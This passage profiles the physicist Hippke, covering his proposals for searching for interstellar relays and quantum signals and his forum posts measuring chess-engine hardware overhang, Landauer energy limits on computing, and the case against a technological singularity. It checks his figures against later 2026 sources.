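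Seeing the relay is much harder. A metre-sized object at that distance reflects too little sunlight for even a 30-metre telescope to detect. Its transmissions would be undetectable too, because their beams are so narrow that almost none of the light would reach the Earth. The search can succeed only if the relay aims a light at us. A one-metre telescope could detect a one-watt laser in a 30-minute exposure.

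If such a search finds nothing, it rules out only relays that signal to Earth. Hippke thought that some explorers might prefer to hide, and the search would miss a hidden relay even if every calculation about its position were correct.

### The case for quantum signals

In *Searching for interstellar quantum communications*, Hippke points out that a steady data link could be as bright as one of the brightest stars without triggering the detectors in existing laser searches, which look for flashes of tens of photons per square metre within a nanosecond. Searches for narrow laser lines would miss it too, because a laser that carries data at a very high rate spreads over a range of colours.

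He then argues that a sender would prefer quantum communication, which uses properties of light that ordinary signals do not use. One reason is security. Two parties can share a secret key in the quantum states of photons, and an eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them, which reveals the interception. This matters only to senders with secrets to keep from rivals, which Hippke considers plausible for any civilisation with factions, like our own.

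Another reason is efficiency, since a quantum receiver that measures many photons together, instead of one at a time, can extract up to about a third more information from the same light. Hippke admits that this "does not seem like much, but why waste it?" One possible reason to forgo the gain is that the equipment is difficult to build, although he expects it to become trivial in time. He also speculates that civilisations might want to connect their quantum computers, or might use the technology to keep less advanced species out of the conversation.

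#### Can the signal survive the journey?

Quantum states are fragile, so the argument also requires that they survive the trip. Hippke compares the dust and gas between the Earth and Proxima Centauri with the air crossed in the longest successful experiment on Earth, which sent entangled photons 144 kilometres. He puts the air at 172,800 kilograms per square metre and the dust and gas at 3 × 10⁻⁸. He calls this a difference of eight orders of magnitude. His own figures give almost thirteen, but either way the photons would pass through far less matter in space.

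Photon loss is a more serious problem. Even a tight beam is much wider than any telescope by the time it arrives, so nearly all of its photons miss. Hippke accepts that this excludes every method that needs most of the photons. He suggests squeezed light, in which either the brightness or the phase fluctuates less than in a laser beam. However, squeezed light becomes more like ordinary laser light as photons are lost at random, so almost none of the squeezing would remain after interstellar losses.

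#### How a telescope could tell

Hippke proposes several tests with existing equipment. None would decode a message, but each could show that a light source is artificial.

- **Arrival times:** Astronomers can measure how often two photons arrive together, compared with what chance would produce. The ratio is 2 for ideal starlight, 1 for a laser and below 1 for some quantum signals. Hippke treats any value under 2 as a hint of an artificial signal, but measurements of ordinary sunlight have given 1.45 because detectors are too slow. Only a value below 1 would be convincing.
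- **Camera images:** In ordinary light, the variance between pixels grows in proportion to brightness. Squeezed light adds a tiny curve to this line, with a coefficient of about one in a million. The test needs no new equipment, but a camera with a slightly uneven response could produce the same curve.
- **Identical photons:** Two telescopes send light from one star to a half-transparent mirror. Two identical photons that meet there always leave on the same side, whereas different photons do so only half the time. Hippke suggests checking the 100 brightest stars in this way.

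### Would senders make the same choices?

All these proposals assume that a sender would choose the solution Hippke considers best, but the best solution changes with technology. In 1959 Morrison rejected light for interstellar messages because it would "demand very complicated techniques", and the first laser appeared only months later. Hippke also concedes that his relay network may not be the best possible design. The motives he assumes differ between proposals too, since a sender who wants to exclude beginners would not build a beacon for them.

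In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) catalogue places and ways to look for alien technology, including the Sun's gravitational lens and light sails. They warn that the catalogue mixes mature ideas with speculative ones. They prefer to base searches on anomaly detection, which means looking for anything that known natural processes do not explain. This avoids guesses about a sender's plans, but anyone who examines enough data without a hypothesis will find some striking patterns by chance, which is why the fast radio burst claim failed. Hippke's later method at least specifies where to look and what signal to expect before the search begins.

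### The risks of contact

Hippke also considered sending a message to a possible relay. A kilowatt laser and a telescope 10 centimetres wide would deliver about 1,000 photons per second to a one-metre receiver at 1,000 astronomical units. Critics fear that such messages could attract a hostile civilisation. Hippke cites the counter-argument that a probe in the Solar System would already know about us and could have done harm long ago.

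In 2018 Hippke and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, wrote *Message decontamination is impossible*. They concluded that nobody could be certain of making a complex message from space safe. If people needed a computer to read it, it could contain harmful code.

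## Writing on AI as "hippke": chess programs and the energy limits of computing

Hippke's writing on AI appears on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, under his surname, hippke. The evidence that the account is his is circumstantial, but it all points to him. The posts give computing costs in euros, cite an astrophysics paper by Freeman Dyson and mention *Emilia Galotti*, a play that many Germans read at school. The chess measurements also fit his background in statistics and IT.

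He ran his first chess tests in 2019 and published the results in August 2020 as *Measuring hardware overhang*. He wanted to run similar tests on other problems, such as voice and image recognition, and thought this might lead to an academic paper.

### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

A hardware overhang exists when there is enough computing power for a task but the algorithms do not yet use it well. Hippke considered this relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Training a neural network takes far more computing power than running it, so if a developer built an AGI on a very large computer, many slower machines might be able to run copies of it immediately.

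Chess suited the experiment because chess programs go back to 1956 and players have Elo ratings, whose differences predict the results of games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850. Hippke measured how much computing power a newer program would need to play at that level.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016. Chess programs search ahead through possible positions, and a slower computer gets through fewer of them in the same time, so he could imitate old hardware by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search. He simulated 10,000 games in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, which tied the results to known ratings. He then used old benchmarks to convert search speed into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS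 into a year.

On a 2019 computer with about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. The Intel 486 at 100 MHz, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With better software, an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

The date is approximate. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of in a 486. Old processors also search fewer chess positions per MIPS than new ones. In the benchmarks he cited, a recent AMD processor searched about 47 positions per second for each MIPS and a Pentium 150 only 20, although his comment swaps the two numbers. Correcting for this difference between processors would move the date by about two years. Stockfish also never played a person at these speeds, so the comparison with Kasparov assumes that programs and people are rated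 on the same scale.

The drop from 100,000 to 68 MIPS is a factor of about 1,500, or three orders of magnitude. This is how much more power a 2019 computer had than it needed to play at Kasparov's level. Measuring the gain from better algorithms requires comparing Stockfish with an older program of equal strength. Hippke put this gain at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. At his rate of one doubling every 18 months, ten years is a factor of 100, which fits the lower end of his range. A commenter who read the values off his graph got only 1.5 orders of magnitude, about 30-fold, for programs from around 2000. Another reader, using later graphs by Hippke, estimated a 50-fold gain over the winner of the 1995 computer championship.

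Hippke expected future algorithms to improve the use of today's hardware by a similar amount. One commenter objected that Stockfish's lead over Deep Blue only proves that there was an overhang in 1997. The commenter argued that today's chess programs may already be close to the best possible, and that a task as simple as adding two numbers never had an overhang.

### An old chess program on a modern computer

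In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (July 2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of 1,000 to 10,000 dollars for a fuller experiment. He wanted to know how easily people can improve software, because this affects how fast AI might improve itself. A new chess program may be better on computers of any speed, or its programmers may have adapted it to faster ones. To separate these effects, Christiano proposed running a new program on old hardware and an old program on new hardware. Hippke had already done the first of these, and Christiano said he would probably pay him 1,000 dollars for it.

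Before testing the other half, Hippke guessed that algorithms accounted for about 70% of the progress over 25 years and hardware for 30%. He based this on Stockfish's gain of 700 points over eight years at constant speed, compared with the 375 points he credited to hardware. In his comment, he put the hardware gain at 400-fold, but at his rate of 70 points per doubling, 375 points correspond to about 40-fold.

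Hippke described the difficulties of the test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He and Christiano had both favoured Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but its early versions could not communicate with modern testing software. He chose Rebel 6 instead, because its author had converted it to do so. Stockfish beat it in all 1,000 games of an overnight run, so Hippke could not tell how much weaker Rebel was.

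He then rented a cloud server that could play 18 games at once. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18 and won none, as hippke reported in a comment. He calculated a difference of 941 ± 63 Elo points. Stockfish had a rating of 3,630 at this speed, and Rebel had 2,415 on a Pentium 90, a PC processor from 1994. The rest is arithmetic:

Rebel on the modern computer: 3,630 − 941 = 2,689

Gain from hardware: 2,689 − 2,415 = 274

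Total gap: 3,630 − 2,415 = 1,215

Hardware's share: 274 / 1,215 ≈ 23%

Hippke credited the other 77% to algorithms. The error of 63 points alone means the hardware share could be between 17% and 28%. The share also depends on the rating list. Hippke had earlier given Stockfish 13 a rating of 3,544, which would lower the share to 17%.

#### Why there is no fixed percentage

Over a shorter period, hardware mattered more. Hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good PC processors became about eight times faster between those years, and the old version gained 189 points when run at eight times the speed. The full gap was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which inflate differences. Hardware therefore explained 30% to 50% of the progress.

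Hardware's share changes with the length of the period because each doubling of speed adds less than the one before. In a test of another program, Houdini 3, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while going from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Over a longer period, more of the hardware progress falls in the range where extra speed adds little. Hippke estimated the share at about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25, and concluded that "a fixed percentage is not a good answer".

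The effect of a change in speed also depends on the program. Rebel searched about 200 times as many positions per move on the modern computer as on the Pentium, but this closed less than a quarter of the gap. Stockfish 13 lost its whole advantage over Rebel when it searched only one 800th as many positions. An old program gains little from extra speed because it is already on the flat part of its curve, while a new one loses a lot once it is slow enough to reach the steep part. Faster hardware has therefore helped more than better software in reaching the standard of 1995, but better software was essential for reaching the standard of 2015 because the old programs could not get there on any realistic computer.

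Several commenters doubted that chess can serve as a model for AI. Chess programs improved through many small tricks that work only in chess, whereas a single discovery can transform other fields. Neural networks also need more memory and computing power, and nobody could have trained a modern one on a PC from the 1990s. Language models also depend on data, which Hippke's division into hardware and algorithms leaves out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with the methods and data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient.

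Christiano's question about adaptation to bigger computers applies to language models too. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. If most progress came from such algorithms, an AI that improved its own software would soon make slower progress without more hardware. Davidson thinks the effect is real but probably small.

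### The energy argument for an AI winter

In *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* (2020), Hippke argued that physical limits could cause another AI winter, a period in which progress in AI slows and interest fades. The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

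Hippke calculated that the most advanced chips of 2020 used 1,175 times this much energy each time a transistor switched, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Computers had become 15 orders of magnitude more efficient in eight decades, leaving room for only three more. A computation that used $1,000 worth of electricity in 2020 might one day use $1 worth, but conventional computers could then improve little further. He argued that AI had been advancing largely because developers used more computing power, so progress would slow unless they found better algorithms fast enough. He expected chips to reach the limit in about 20 years, or in ten if losses in the wiring set a higher limit.

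#### How low the floor is

Hippke's later post on the singularity puts the lowest possible energy cost at about 1 euro per 10²² floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that AI training consists of. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. The floor is therefore

10²² / (3.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule

*Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers. The close match with Hippke's figure is partly luck, because the two estimates rest on different assumptions. Hippke's figure implies about 1.2 million switches per operation, each at the Landauer limit, and a commenter thought a million was too many. Ho and colleagues assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, each at 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, then added the energy lost in wires and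 scaled the result to 16 bits. Their estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

Hippke's own example implies a remaining improvement of four orders of magnitude rather than three. He put the electricity for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at 350,000 dollars. Training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about 30 euros at his floor. One reason for the discrepancy is that he assumed 7 trillion operations per second for each graphics processor. The processor is an older model than the 2020 chips, but it can do many more operations per second at the lower precision used in AI.

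#### Ways around the limit

Hippke listed several developments that could delay the winter, such as cheaper energy or reversible computers, which would avoid the limit because they do not erase information. A lower temperature would also help. In a later comment he described Dyson's idea that a civilisation could store energy and use less and less of it to think as the universe cools, but he added that this would not work because the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

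Commenters objected, more immediately, that algorithms had never stopped improving. OpenAI had measured a 44-fold gain in training efficiency over seven years on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. They also objected that the Landauer limit restricts only how efficient a computer can be, so people could still supply more electricity. By one commenter's rough estimate, the sunlight reaching the United States carries about 100,000 times as much power as the country's computers consume.

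Ho and colleagues make the same point using their own estimate of the floor. A training run that used as much energy as the whole world consumed in 2021 could perform about 10³⁵ operations, ten billion times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Nobody would pay for such a run, but developers could go far beyond GPT-4 before energy alone stopped them. Hippke's floor is therefore plausible, but the AI winter he derived from it is much less certain.

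### The case against a technological singularity

In September 2021 Hippke applied the same lower limit to the technological singularity, a runaway rise in machine intelligence through repeated self-improvement. In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, he set out the assumptions under which growth would stop before a singularity.

Hippke gave a 90% probability that the Landauer limit holds, reversible computing stays impractical, and energy therefore costs at least about 1 euro per 10²² operations. One commenter was willing to accept the first two parts but gave less than a 1% chance that the price is a fundamental limit, because it assumes current technology. The objection is fair, since the price depends on the cost of electricity and on the number of switches per operation, about a million.

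Hippke's other main premise, which he puts at 80%, is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. His reasons mostly concern speed. By Amdahl's law, the part of a task that can't be divided among processors limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole task. If that part is a tenth of the work, even a million processors can't speed up the task more than tenfold. Running a chip at a higher frequency uses disproportionately more power, and running many copies of an AI agent does not speed up most projects in proportion to the number of copies. These limits make it hard to increase speed, but a better design could still be more intelligent at the same speed.

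A commenter cited language models in support of this premise, since their performance rises much more slowly than their size. But they doubted that this limits the models' usefulness, because gorillas have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, yet a human is far more than twice as productive.

Hippke also assumed that algorithms would eventually stop improving, but gave no separate probability for this. If the two main premises are independent, the chance that both hold is 72%. Even if both hold, they imply only that growth stops at some level. Hippke concluded that it would probably stop before a singularity, and a commenter asked what the basis for this was. An AI that doubled its abilities ten times beyond human level in a week and then levelled off would still be far more capable than humans.

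Hippke answered that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than humans can exist. He wrote that human IQ reaches about 200 and that the maximum might be 210. Others thought it unlikely that evolution had come so close to the maximum, since it also selected for many other traits and could work only with biological materials. Even an AI no cleverer than the best humans would change the world if it were a thousand times faster. Hippke's argument depends on a ceiling near human level, for which he offers no evidence.

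The human brain was another counterexample. By the age of 20, a person's brain has used about 3 megawatt-hours of energy, which would cost about 300 euros at Hippke's electricity price, so a very intelligent mind need not take much energy to train. Hippke objected that people also inherit about 700 megabytes of DNA, which evolution took millions of years to produce. The commenter replied that writing this much information at 10⁻²¹ joules per bit would take only about 6 picojoules. The enormous resources evolution used suggest that an intelligent design may be hard to find, but they do not increase the energy the design needs once someone has found it.

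### The GPT-4 test

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Hippke tested whether it had learned a general picture of the world from its training texts. In *Exploring GPT4′s world model*, he concluded that its understanding was "stuck somewhere in primary school". He reported that it failed a question about how long three friends' 24-minute walk to school would take if thirty others joined them, as well as questions about rounding numbers, clock hands and a Solar System full of soup.

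Readers who put the questions to GPT-4 reported that it got most or all of them right, and one suspected that Hippke had used an older model. Hippke had described the failures without giving the full answers, so nobody could check what had gone wrong. The GPT-4 post is much weaker evidence than his chess tests, for which he had published the commands and settings. Language models have also advanced a great deal since the post.

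### The forecasts in 2026

Hippke's earliest date for the energy limit is about 2030, so it is too early to test his forecast. In 2023 Ho and colleagues put the H100, then a leading AI chip from Nvidia, at 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, about 200 times below their estimated maximum. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system achieves up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of its predecessor when AI agents write code. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, gives Nvidia's earlier figure of about ten times. Both figures count tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so they can include gains from software, memory and lower precision, and do not show how much of the factor of 200 is left.

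Energy has nevertheless become a constraint. Hsiao describes electricity, rather than silicon, as the scarce resource for data centres. But this is a shortage of power supply, and chips are still far from the Landauer limit.

AI progress has sped up since Hippke's forecast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this measure leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems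 and write code.

The acceleration may come partly from an overhang. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the recent pace may not last.

*Updates from METR report* (2026), by Davidson, considers whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of computing power, which Davidson takes as evidence against the strongest versions of the argument that computing power is a bottleneck. A shortage could still slow research later, much as Hippke's premise about diminishing returns would predict, so the singularity argument remains open.
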